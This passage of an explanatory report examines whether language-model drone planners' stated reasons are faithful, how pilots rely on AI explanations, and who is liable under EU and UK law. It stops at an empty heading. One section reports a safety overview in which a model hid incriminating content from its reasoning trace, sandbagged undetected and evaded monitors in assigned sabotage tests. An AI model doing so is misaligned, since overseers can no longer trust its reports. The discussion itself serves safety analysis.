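Foutter and colleagues tested whether models' reasons and actions respond to a change in the scene. They used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. They then used it to assess whether each model's reason responded, whether its path responded, and whether the model had recognised the hazard and acted because of it. The Pinocchio planner met the last and strictest standard in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. The abstract reports this difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

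With a cyclist painted into the road, the planner trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. Someone who read only these reasons would have thought both systems were responding safely.

The paper treats these results as directional, since none of the models had trained on AI-generated pictures. A difference of two scenes is weak evidence that training for consistency helps in emergencies. The low scores of every system seem more informative. All the tests were also "open-loop", meaning software scored the predicted paths without a car driving them, so the results do not show how errors build up on the road.

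### Why a consistent reason can still be false

Under Foutter and colleagues' definition of strict faithfulness, overwriting a step in the trace must change the action to match, and the image must not be able to restore the original action by another route. Replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right", for example, must produce a right turn. A planner that meets this definition will pass all five checks if the checks are perfect, so Foutter and colleagues call passing them necessary for faithfulness.

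Passing all five checks does not show that the stated reasons led to the action, because a planner can write a consistent trace while choosing its action another way. Suppose a drone's planner has learned to land on the nearest flat-coloured patch when the battery is low, and it also writes "the ground is clear, so it is safe to land". If the ground is clear, the trace passes all five checks, although the stated reason played no part in the choice.

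The claim that passing is necessary also depends on an assumption. In the tarpaulin case, "the ground is clear, so it is safe to land" fails the image check because the ground isn't clear. But it may still be a faithful account, since the misreading may have caused the landing. The paper rules out such cases by assuming that every step of a faithful trace correctly reflects the step before it. An investigator should therefore treat a failed image check as evidence of a perception error, which doesn't show that the drone acted for a different reason.

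Training a planner against a critic could also make the checks less useful. Foutter and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated critic can push a planner towards spurious consistency. The planner could learn to write tidier traces without changing how it selects actions, and those traces would pass the checks more often but give an investigator less information.

### What carries over from cars to drones

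The method should transfer to drones better than the percentages. The checks need an image, a written trace, a command and a path, all of which a drone system can store. But engineers would have to replace road manoeuvres such as lane changes with flight manoeuvres and include altitude in the path check. They would also need to compare the justification with the path the planner requested, because wind or a failsafe can make the drone fly a different path.

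The answer also depends on the drone's design. Alpamayo has access to the image when it generates a path, so the image can affect the path directly, not only through the written reason. In a drone whose planner receives only text, the image can affect the plan only through the description. The description therefore helps cause the plan, but the planner's stated reason for choosing one site over another may still be unfaithful. A system like OpenFlyV2 outputs waypoints without a written plan, so there is no stated reason to test.

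### What developers report about reasoning traces

Research on general language models gives similar grounds for caution. In one type of test, researchers cut a model's reasoning trace short and ask for the answer early. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the missing sentences to reach it. Foutter and colleagues review this work and conclude that plausible reasons need not match a model's computation, that unfaithful traces also occur in natural settings, and that many measures of faithfulness have limited power to identify causes.

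Developers also study monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, by reading its trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra can better control what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks that testers had assigned. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

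The overview doesn't say how often Astra's traces omit a real influence. Most of these findings also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. A drone planner normally has no such instruction, so the tests reveal little about cases where it honestly misreads a tarpaulin. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore behave better overall while its traces become less reliable evidence of misbehaviour.

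Future designs may make reasoning traces even less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's "looped" design, which passes data through some of the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

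The usual reply is that a trace can help with monitoring even when it's a poor explanation. OpenAI still monitors Astra's tool use as an additional layer of protection. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that the company says trace monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, although some of those researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling the method "fragile". According to Winsome Marketing's summary of an OpenAI study of 13 evaluations, monitoring traces worked substantially better than monitoring actions alone. This account is second-hand, but the result is plausible because a monitor that reads a trace may catch a dangerous plan before the model acts on it.

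An imperfect trace could still help, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of a drone's proposed landings are dangerous, and that a warning sign appears in the trace in 60% of the dangerous cases and 2% of the safe ones. When the sign appears, the chance of danger rises from 5% to about 61%, which is high enough to justify stopping the landing. When the sign is absent, the chance falls only to about 2%. Monitoring the trace is therefore valuable, but a trace without the sign would not prove that the landing was safe or that the stated reason was true.

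### Testing the reason for the tarpaulin landing

An investigator can test a stated reason by removing the information it cites from the model's input and checking whether the choice changes. Suppose the planner in the tarpaulin case receives the text label "clear ground" and the battery level, and its stated reason for landing there is that the ground is clear. Its other options were to continue the inspection or land on a bare patch further away.

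The investigator keeps the same model version, prompt and settings, then replaces "clear ground" with "unknown surface". In separate runs, the investigator keeps the original label but raises the battery level from 12% to 80%. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, each combination needs many runs. These invented results show how often the planner chose the tarpaulin in 100 runs:

| Label in the planner's input | Battery at 12% | Battery at 80% |
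|---|---|---|
| "Clear ground" | 91 | 8 |
| "Unknown surface" | 84 | 5 |

Changing the label to remove the stated reason reduces the landings from 91 to 84, a difference that could easily be chance. Raising the battery level reduces them from 91 to 8, so the stated reason leaves out the main influence. The test also reveals a fault missing from the explanation: when the battery is low, the planner usually lands even on a surface it can't identify. If changing the label had instead reduced the landings to 10, the investigator would have had good evidence that the label mattered.

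Several things could make this test misleading:

- The planner may also receive the camera image. Changing the label alone would then leave the image free to influence the choice, so the investigator would have to edit both.
- An edited image may look unnatural, and the model may react to the editing itself. Making a similar edit to an irrelevant part of the field would help to detect this.
- Two reasons may each be enough on their own. If a stored map also marks the field as a landing site, removing either the label or the map entry might change nothing, even though removing both would prevent the landing.

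The result also applies only to the inputs the investigator tried. It shows that the battery level mattered in this situation, but not how training produced that tendency.

### Putting attributions into words

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Meer, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) used it in *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* to explain how a drone switches between mobile-phone towers. A neural network trained by trial and error makes the decisions from inputs such as the drone's position, signal strength and the amount of data waiting to be sent. A separate language model then turns the attributions into sentences.

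The attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. For each input i, the method averages the change that i makes when added to every possible set S of the other inputs:

ψᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set S, and v is the model's output. With two inputs, the formula averages two differences. In the tarpaulin table, the low battery adds 79 landings when the surface is unknown (84 − 5) and 83 when the label is "clear ground" (91 − 8), so its Shapley value is 81. The "clear ground" label adds 3 landings with a full battery and 7 with a low one, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the whole difference between 5 and 91 landings. A language model given these numbers could write that the drone landed there mainly because its battery was low.

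This approach starts from measurements of what influenced the decision, so anyone with those numbers can check the explanation. But the language model's explanation can still misstate them. In Meer and colleagues' sample explanation, the network switches towers because the new one's signal is 40% stronger. But in their simulated data, waiting data and position generally had more influence than signal strength. The sample may still be right, since individual decisions can differ from the overall pattern, but a reader would need that decision's attributions to check.

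Meer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could hallucinate or reinforce what an operator already believes. They propose fixed sentence templates, confidence scores and human review as safeguards. They report the number of tower switches and the attributions, but they do not test whether the sentences are accurate. Confidence scores may not solve the problem. Emami and colleagues describe a drone navigation system built on GPT-4.1-nano whose confidence scores did not match its performance well.

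Attribution is harder when the decision-maker is a large language model. An exact calculation needs every combination of inputs. Just 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, and a camera image has far more than 20 pixels. Meer and colleagues use an approximation that works backwards through the network, but this requires access to the weights. With a closed cloud model, an investigator could still vary a few named inputs, such as the battery level and the surface label, and measure how the decisions change.

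### Causal reasoning modules

Emami and colleagues suggest that causal reasoning could make drone decisions easier to audit. Their system for groups of drones, FlyAdapt, combines data caching and verification with a causal reasoning engine assisted by a language model. They report that it substantially reduces delay and intercepts most of the attacks tested. However, they do not measure explanation quality, so their results do not show whether FlyAdapt's explanations are faithful.

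A method described as "causal" does not necessarily explain a decision. *Multimodal Causal Reasoning for UAV Object Detection* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called backdoor adjustment to help a detector recognise objects under different imaging conditions. If most tarpaulins in the training pictures appear in bright sunlight, for example, a detector might learn to associate tarpaulins with brightness. The adjustment aims to remove such misleading associations. This could prevent a wrong label, but it would not show why a planner chose to land. To show that, a causal module would need to identify which inputs influenced the planner's choice, and an investigator would need to test its answer by changing those inputs.

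### Fixed menus of manoeuvres

A fixed menu of options, such as DroneServer's tools, makes decisions easier to explain by limiting what the model can decide. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes a stricter design. A half-billion-parameter model on the drone judges only whether a type of object is likely to move and how much clearance the drone should leave, and it does not generate waypoints. The software enforces a fixed output format and stores the model's answer for each type of object, so the model runs again only when the drone encounters an unfamiliar type.

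If the drone passes too close to a truck, an engineer can look up the stored clearance for trucks and check whether the navigation software respected it. The engineer can then tell whether the verdict or the path planning was wrong without relying on the model's explanation. But one verdict covers every object of the same type, so a parked truck and one about to pull away would get the same clearance.

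Menus also make counterfactual tests easier, because an investigator can count how often the model chooses "land" or "continue" instead of comparing hundreds of slightly different paths. Menus do not reveal why the model chose an option, and a badly designed menu can hide the model's doubt. If the tarpaulin drone's menu contained only "land here" and "continue", the model could not request a closer look. Adding "hover and ask the remote pilot" would give it a safer option, and the record would show when it chose that option, although the model could still give a false reason for the choice.

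## Do explanations help the people who supervise drones?

Emami and colleagues expect explanations in ordinary language to increase trust, reduce operators' mental load and let non-experts control drones. Testing these claims requires experiments with people. An explanation helps a remote pilot if it leads to better decisions, and above all if it helps the pilot reject a bad proposal. More trust is a benefit only when the system is reliable. In the tarpaulin case, a reassuring explanation could have made the pilot approve the landing sooner.

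### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. How often someone agrees with a system doesn't measure this ability, because a person who accepts all of its advice has a perfect agreement rate.

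Many experiments therefore use two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas. Participants make a judgement, see the system's advice, and then judge again. The measures count only the cases where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is correct:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met correct advice

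Relative self-reliance = correct first judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements that met wrong advice

Ideally, both equal 1. As an invented example, suppose a remote pilot judges whether 20 landing sites are safe, then sees the system's verdict on each:

| Pilot's first judgement | System's verdict | Sites | What the pilot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | Keeps all 9 judgements |
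| Wrong | Right | 5 | Changes 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps 1 and changes 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps both |

The pilot's relative AI reliance is 4/5, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 0.25. Correct judgements rise from 13 to 14, so the advice seems to help slightly. But the pilot also dropped three of four correct objections, and one of those could have been about a man under a tarpaulin.

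### The intrusion-alert experiment

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to drone security in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of a cyber-attack in a drone's network traffic and movements. The study's system was a conventional classifier that got 81% of its test cases right.

The team split 57 people into three equal groups and asked everyone to audit the same 20 alerts. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard charting which inputs had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The last group could question a conversational assistant built on Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, which drew on the same kinds of evidence and summarised it in prose. The team chose alerts so that the system was right on 14 and wrong on six. Some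 of the wrong verdicts carried high confidence, so participants could not assume that a confident verdict was right.

| Average per group | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Taken at face value, both kinds of explanation improved accuracy but made people much worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. The effect was stronger with the assistant, which participants rated slightly more useful than the dashboard. The assistant's users scored barely above the 0.70 that someone would get by accepting every verdict without looking. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the evidence.

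The experiment's design limits what it can show about drone pilots. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but not with flying. They audited alerts after the event, with no aircraft in the air. The language model explained another program's verdict, so the results don't show how people respond when a model explains its own plan. Each person's self-reliance score was based on at most six alerts.

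A more serious problem is that *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had already published almost all of the numbers, as the results of an experiment on loan decisions. For the three matching groups, the two papers give the same average agreement, switching and reliance scores, the same standard deviations (how spread out the scores are) for every measure, and the same five test statistics to two decimal places. Apart from some p-values, the papers differ only in the average accuracies of the dashboard and assistant groups, which are 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan study. Nguyen and colleagues neither cite the loan study nor explain the match.

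The test statistics also fit the loan study's sample much better than the drone study's. For relative self-reliance, both papers report H = 38.26, where a larger H means stronger evidence that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives an H of about 38 for the loan study's 306 people in five groups, but only about 11 for the drone study's 57 people in three groups. Unless Nguyen and colleagues can explain this, their figures should not count as independent evidence about drones.

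### What the loan study found

The loan study is therefore the better source for these results, although its subject is much further from drones. Each participant judged ten loan applications with help from a system that was right 70% of the time. One group received no explanations and another used a dashboard. The other three groups used a scripted chat, a scripted chat that compared the system's reasoning with the participant's own, or an assistant built on GPT-4.

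Average relative self-reliance was 0.57 without explanations and between 0.11 and 0.29 with them, with the lowest score in the group that used the GPT-4 assistant. Accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 0.67, with no statistically significant difference between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the system alone. Participants with the GPT-4 assistant were the worst of the four explanation groups at identifying which features mattered most to the system, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those without explanations.

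He and colleagues attribute this to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. That fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a similar imbalance in an earlier experiment, where explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

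### When showing the reasoning helps

Research on supervising uncrewed vehicles is more favourable to explanations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people managed such vehicles with automated advice. When the display showed more of the automation's reasoning, they used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. Information about the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy.

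Other studies mostly agree. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which greater transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also concludes that transparency usually helps, but notes that some experiments found either no benefit or a bias towards agreeing with the automation.

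The type of task may explain part of the difference from the loan study. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for example, 73 students chose which of two vehicles should carry out each of 150 missions, and a map showed both vehicles' routes. A person can check a reason such as "vehicle 1 has the shorter route" at a glance. Checking why a classifier rejected a loan or flagged network traffic as an attack takes much more work.

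Explanations are probably more useful when they point to something the remote pilot can see. "The ground is clear" is more useful beside an enlarged picture of the landing site than in a paragraph about battery level and wind. However, most of the studies that found explanations helpful predate language-model planners, whose stated reasons may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

### What a 90% approval rate can prove

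Krupáš, Urblík and Zolotová (2025), in *Multimodal AI for UAV*, tested an approval screen with a real drone in a laboratory. When the drone detected an obstacle, a phone sent the camera image to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model in the cloud. The model returned one or two simple movements, an explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The operator then approved or rejected the plan.

With one chair in the way, the operators approved nine of ten instructions and the drone completed seven of ten runs. With three chairs, the drone completed five of ten. For safety reasons, the researchers acted as the operators, so the 90% approval rate shows how often the system's designers accepted its proposals. With only ten trials, nine approvals are also compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

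Krupáš and colleagues interpret the rate as a sign of strong alignment between the user's expectations and the model's decisions. But at least two of the three failed runs followed an approved instruction, so approval did not reliably predict success. Approving the instruction may not always have been a mistake, since some runs failed because the drone strayed from its path or detected the obstacle late.

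Even a much larger study could not show from the approval rate alone that people were checking. Suppose ten of 100 proposals are dangerous. A careful pilot rejects eight of the dangerous ones and two safe ones. A careless pilot rejects ten proposals at random, which on average stops one dangerous one. Both pilots approve 90% of the proposals. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which proposals were dangerous. One way is to plant dangerous proposals in a simulator and count how many each pilot rejects.

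The model's confidence score would have been little help to the operators. Its correlation with the researchers' estimates of success was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the paper numbers the trials the same way in each table, the model's average confidence was about 83% for both the successful and the failed runs. The researchers were no better at predicting success. They gave one failed run a 100% chance of success and one successful run a 0% chance.

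Most replies took between 1.4 and 1.7 seconds, but one took 6.4 seconds. That delay matters less if the drone can hover. The researchers rated eight of ten explanations as good, but in one case the model recommended moving left while describing the left side as high risk. An attentive pilot could notice that contradiction without knowing anything about the model.

The team also asked 14 students to rate the explanations, with or without the confidence score. Clarity ratings differed slightly, and the students who could not see the score rated the explanations as more informative, but neither difference was statistically significant. These detailed results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that students found explanations significantly clearer and more informative when they could see the score.

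### Preference and understanding

*Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger user study of the researchers' own system, UAV-GPT, in which one language-model agent plans a drone's task and another carries it out. They showed 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots anonymous video clips of completed tasks and asked which system they liked.

Twenty of the participants compared UAV-GPT with a conventional ground station, the software that pilots normally use to plan and monitor flights. They chose UAV-GPT 55 times out of 100, which could easily be chance. For complex tasks that needed extra software tools, they chose the ground station 13 times and UAV-GPT 11 times. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the delays that language models introduce.

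The other 40 participants compared UAV-GPT with two systems that each used a single language-model agent. They preferred UAV-GPT in 95 of 200 choices and picked it as the easiest to use in 120 of 200. These results are clearer, but the participants judged ease of use from clips of other people's tasks. They did not have to predict the drone's next move, explain its route or find an error in a plan.

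Supervisors need to understand a drone well enough to notice when it is about to do something wrong, and a person can reasonably prefer a system without understanding it. In the loan study, the GPT-4 assistant's users understood the system least, but its explanations scored about as well for clarity and usefulness as the other groups' did. Wang and colleagues could have measured understanding by pausing each clip and asking what the drone would do next, or by including plans with known faults.

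### Time pressure and several drones

Most of these experiments gave people time to think and one decision at a time. A remote pilot with several drones may have neither. Suppose a proper check takes 20 seconds and each drone sends a proposal every two minutes. Checking then takes a sixth of the pilot's time with one drone and all of it with six, which leaves no time to watch the aircraft.

Proposals may also arrive together, because a change in the weather can affect every drone in an area. If five landing proposals arrive at once and can wait only a minute, the pilot has time to check three properly. Checking all five would leave 12 seconds for each. Longer explanations would make this worse, since the pilot would have to read them in the same 12 seconds.

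Rare faults also discourage checking. If one proposal in 200 is dangerous, a pilot who spends 20 seconds on each will take more than an hour, on average, to find one. Tapping "approve" without looking would be harmless the other 199 times. Approval can therefore become a formality even for a conscientious pilot, who may still be blamed when a proposal turns out to be dangerous.

There is little direct evidence about people who approve language-model plans for several drones. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis (Andersson and Othman, 2026), studied a related situation in which 33 participants watched simulated missions with a drone scouting ahead of a ground vehicle. In some missions the vehicle asked participants whether to take over, and in others it continued by itself. The requests made people feel more responsible without a corresponding increase in mental workload. When the drone's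 picture conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, people intervened more often but did not take significantly longer to decide.

These results suggest that occasional, well-timed requests can keep a supervisor involved. But the participants supervised only two vehicles, and neither used a language model to justify its plans. Supervisors who feel responsible may also still miss errors, particularly when requests arrive every few seconds.

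### Getting people to check

The most common proposal is to make people think before they accept advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, the software may require users to make a judgement before it shows them the advice, or to examine the evidence before confirming. He and colleagues cite two experiments in which an intervention reduced over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues used cognitive forcing, and Chiang and Yin used a tutorial on an AI system's limitations.

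Their own results show that an initial judgement is not enough. Every participant in the loan study judged each application before seeing the advice, and those with explanations still abandoned most of their correct judgements when the system was wrong. Judging first may have helped somewhat, but the study had no group that saw the advice immediately to compare against. The scripted chat that compared the system's reasoning with the participant's own also resembled cognitive forcing, but relative self-reliance was 0.26 with this chat and 0.23 with the ordinary one, a negligible difference.

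Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter check for intrusion alerts. When the model's confidence is low, the operator would have to match its claim to a specific trend in the charts before confirming a countermeasure. They have not tested this. A check that appears only at low confidence would miss confident mistakes, and Krupáš and colleagues' results suggest that a small model's confidence score may barely separate good plans from bad ones. Requiring the check every time would be safer for a landing near people.

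*Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) proposes RAVEN, which uses a language model to brief the supervisor of several drones from the viewpoints of safety, ethics and regulation. In one test scenario, a drone has five minutes of battery left and may have to land on a neighbour's lawn. The safety advice is to deliver quickly or land safely, the ethics advice is to avoid recording private property, and the regulatory advice is that the drone must keep away from it.

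RAVEN can condense its advice into two sentences and gives none when conditions are normal, which should limit how much supervisors have to read. The proof of concept shows what advice the system generates, but not whether supervisors make better decisions with it. In the lawn scenario, the supervisor would still have to choose between landing soon and avoiding the property. Since the advice comes from a language model, it could also be wrong but persuasive, like the explanations in the loan study.

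Asking pilots for fewer approvals may help more than improving the text on each screen. A runtime guard could handle routine, reversible actions such as hovering or staying inside a boundary, which would leave pilots more time for landings and flights near people. This would work only if the guard were reliable.

In the tarpaulin case, the software could show the pilot an enlarged picture of the site and ask whether the surface was clear, covered or uncertain before revealing the model's label. If the pilot answered "covered" and the model's label was "clear ground", the software could reject the site automatically. Otherwise, the model's output might persuade the pilot to abandon a correct judgement, as seems to have happened often in the loan study.

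This rule would also reject some good sites. In the invented example of 20 landing sites, the pilot and the system disagreed on nine, and the system was right about five of them. Some of those five could have been safe sites that the pilot had misjudged. A drone with plenty of battery can easily fly to another site, but one with only a minute left might have to land somewhere worse, so the software would need to prompt the pilot before the battery ran that low.

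## Who is liable when a civil drone errs?

In much of Europe, someone harmed by a civil drone could claim compensation from its keeper or owner without proving that anyone made a mistake, and might never need to explain what the language model did. The model's role would matter more when the operator or its insurer later tried to recover the money from the firms that supplied the drone and the model. In the United States, the injured person would usually have to prove negligence or a product defect to get compensation.

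No published court judgment or accident report appears to involve a civil drone flown with a language model, so the answers must come from general rules. They also depend on a few facts not yet given in the invented case. Suppose the accident happens in Germany in 2027. The integrator bought the aircraft from the drone maker, connected the cloud-hosted model, and sold the finished system to the operator under its own name earlier that year.

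### The operator

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets out the duties of organisations and pilots that fly drones. It defines an operator as any person or organisation that operates, or intends to operate, one or more drones. The inspection company is therefore the operator even if it rents the aircraft, the software and the model.

Flights fall into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories according to risk, and an inspection beyond the pilot's sight normally belongs to the specific category. Britain kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UAS.SPEC.050 Responsibilities of the UAS operator*, the operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, if the flight is autonomous, ensure that the pilot's tasks are properly allocated during every phase.

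The European Commission calls a drone operation autonomous only when the remote pilot cannot intervene. The tarpaulin flight was not autonomous, because the pilot could have rejected the landing. Even if a language model planned an entire flight, the flight would still legally have a pilot.

Breaking these rules can bring a penalty and help prove negligence, but national law decides who pays compensation. Germany's Air Traffic Act makes the aircraft's holder liable for accidental injury to people on the ground, whether or not the holder was at fault. The holder is whoever uses the aircraft on their own account and controls its use, here the operator. The man must prove that the drone's operation caused his injury and that the company was its holder. The company can dispute the amount or argue that he was careless himself, but it cannot avoid liability by showing that its pilot was careful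 or that the model's mistake was unforeseeable.

This liability is limited to €600,000 for each injured person, or €36,000 a year if paid as a pension. To recover more from the operator, the man would have to prove fault under ordinary negligence law. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 similarly lets someone on the ground claim from the aircraft's owner without proving negligence, unless the injured person's own negligence contributed to the harm.

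Strict liability helps victims only if the company can pay. EU Regulation 785/2004 therefore requires aircraft operators to insure against harm to third parties. The minimum for an aircraft under 500 kg is 750,000 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly €0.9 million. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kg, but Germany requires insurance for light drones too.

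The usual argument for strict liability is that people on the ground cannot protect themselves from an aircraft, while its operator profits from the flight and can buy insurance. The main objection is that the operator pays for mistakes it could not have prevented, such as a bad model update. Whether that is unfair depends largely on how easily the operator can recover the money from whoever caused the mistake.

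### The remote pilot

The UK CAA's *UAS.SPEC.060 Responsibilities of the remote pilot* requires pilots to be fit and competent, to know the manufacturer's instructions, and to get up-to-date information about restricted zones before a flight. The EU rules also require them to stop a flight when continuing it may endanger people. In the lower-risk open category, the UK CAA's *UAS.OPEN.060 Responsibilities of the remote pilot* also requires pilots to observe the surroundings and check for obstacles before starting. A check at take-off would not cover an emergency landing site several kilometres away.

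To claim from the pilot personally, the man would have to prove that the pilot failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. His case would depend largely on what the approval screen showed. If it showed an enlarged picture with a hand sticking out from under the tarpaulin, he would have a good case. If it showed only the words "clear ground" and gave the pilot ten seconds to decide, the pilot could argue that any careful person would have approved. The pilot could also argue that staff were trained to rely on the label.

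An injured person has little reason to seek compensation from the pilot when the pilot's employer is strictly liable and insured. Even if the employer compensates the injured person, the aviation authority can still investigate the pilot, the employer can dismiss them, and a prosecutor can charge them with causing injury through negligence.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The man can also claim from the firms that made the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took all reasonable care. It uses "economic operators" to mean manufacturers, importers and other suppliers, rather than people who operate drones.

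A claimant must normally prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to learn after sale. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. According to the Directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

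One wrong label does not automatically make the drone defective, since the Directive sets no permitted error rate. The man's lawyers would probably do better to criticise the whole system than the label. They could argue that the public is entitled to expect a drone not to land near people based only on one model's description, with no second sensor and no useful picture for the pilot. An expert could support this argument from the system's design without explaining the model's weights.

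If he still struggles to prove his case, Article 10 allows the court to presume parts of it:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible use in the tarpaulin case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective | The integrator withholds the prompt or the landing image |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The system lacks a logging function that the law requires |
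| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective | The drone came down on a person in good weather |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | A system that mistakes covered objects for bare ground lands on one |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can trace the label through the weights, but tests produce similar mistakes |

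The third row is less certain than it looks, because the integrator would reply that the drone correctly carried out a landing that a person had approved. The last row matters most for language models, because the recitals list machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its features make proof hard.

Defendants can rebut every presumption, but an integrator that cannot explain its own system's decision will find this difficult. Opacity, which normally makes the injured person's case harder to prove, can therefore become a problem for the manufacturer.

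Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. Disclosure covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a firm lawfully deleted the old model before the claim, the claimant may have to rely instead on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

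The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover businesses' own losses or property that people use only for work. If the drone had broken the power line instead, the power company would have had to bring a claim in contract or negligence.

### The date and the national laws

The new rules apply to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the EU recently corrected the text from "after December 9" to "after December 8". The 1985 law still covers older products. Drones sold in November 2026 may fly for years, so for some time people injured in otherwise identical accidents could have different rights.

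An old drone can come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, even by a software update, because the Directive then treats it as a new product. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Giving a language model control over landings on a drone designed for manual flight would probably qualify. A routine update that slightly changes how the model labels fabric probably would not, although courts have not yet settled which changes count.

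EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more had prepared draft laws. The remaining twelve had published no draft, and five of them, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its act appeared in the official gazette on 27 October and takes effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

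If a member state misses the deadline for writing a directive into national law, an injured person normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company under general EU law. A court must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for failing to act.

Britain is at an earlier stage. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October on treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year.

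### The drone maker

The drone maker must supply an aircraft and autopilot that are as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The man would have to prove that one of them was defective and contributed to the accident. On the facts given, the autopilot landed the aircraft as commanded, so he could argue only that the aircraft should have had a sensor to check the ground below.

The maker is also liable for a defective component that someone else added, if the maker authorised or consented to the addition. Merely making the connection technically possible or failing to forbid it does not count as consent. A maker that publishes a standard MAVLink interface is therefore fairly safe from this liability, unlike one that advertises the integrator's software as an official add-on.

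The maker's best defence is that the aircraft was sound when it left the factory and the integrator added the dangerous part without the maker's approval. If the maker is based outside the EU, the man can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

### The integrator

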